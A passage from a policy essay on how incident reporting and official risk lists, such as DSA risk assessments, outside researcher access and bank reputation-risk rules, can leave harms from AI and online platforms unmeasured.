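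Pooling incident reports cannot help with a harm that nobody notices, and companies rarely report AI incidents themselves. Lawyers who discourage written findings about cyberattacks would probably discourage AI incident reports too, unless the law kept those reports out of court. That protection would, however, deprive victims of evidence.

Reporting rules also shape what others measure later, as state data breach laws did for the first cyber insurers. If AI incident rules cover only sudden accidents, insurers and researchers may know a lot about accidents but little about slow decline.

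### Letting outsiders add to the list

Another remedy is an open category that people outside the company can fill. Article 40 of the DSA creates a version of this by letting approved researchers ask a platform for data to study systemic risks in the EU. A national regulator checks the application and forwards a formal request to the platform. Because the law only loosely defines systemic risk, researchers can propose a harm that the platform's assessment omitted. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) warns that this loose definition also creates difficulties for the requests.

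Outside researchers have found harms that a company's own risk assessment left out. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group reports a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old in Ireland watching a video about eating disorders for the first time. One in three of the videos YouTube then recommended contained harmful material on the subject. Google's assessment had named addiction as a risk to children but did not describe this failure. The result fits the chatbot experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which people who started from a list written by insiders found fewer risks.

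But outsiders need both access to data and a company that responds. ECNL notes that some platforms may restrict access, as X has done, and that many organisations lack the skills to analyse the data. It also found it unclear whether consulting affected communities had any influence on the assessments. An open category would need a rule requiring the company to answer each entry within a set time and give reasons if it takes no action.

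Open lists are also vulnerable to pressure from people with money or a cause. One commenter on the bank rule feared that powerful customers or investors could use claims about reputation as an "economic heckler's veto" over whom banks serve. A company could limit this by asking for evidence of harm before it scores an entry, but people with small, untraceable losses are often the least able to supply it.

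### Box-ticking and new blind spots

Companies can end up checking only for the harms on official lists. ECNL asks whether the DSA assessments are "tick-box exercises" filled with unverified claims, and X's answer to heavy use is the kind of entry it means. Staff who spend months writing a 100-page report also have less time to test the product. A large platform can spare that time more easily than a small firm, which may copy another company's answers.

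Published frameworks can leave gaps as well. To assess risks to children, TikTok used a scheme from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that sorts risks into content, contact, conduct and contract. TikTok did not assess contract risks or those that cut across the categories, so it did not examine privacy and commercial exploitation. Officials' priorities can also limit which harms organisations look for. The EU board that oversees the DSA devoted an early section of its second overview, published in July 2026, to protecting minors (European Board for Digital Services (2026)), and American states have also concentrated on teenagers in their cases against chatbot makers. Neither priority fits well with harm to an adult who gradually loses the habit of making decisions alone.

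Governments can also remove categories for political reasons. The White House told NIST to take misinformation out of its AI framework. Bank supervisors kept reputation risk on their list for about 30 years, then stopped examining for it within a few months of each other. In June 2026 they deleted further mentions of it from joint documents, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk* (2026). Banks could still track their reputations for their own reasons, but a bank that had copied its categories from the examiners' handbook no longer had a reason to keep that one.
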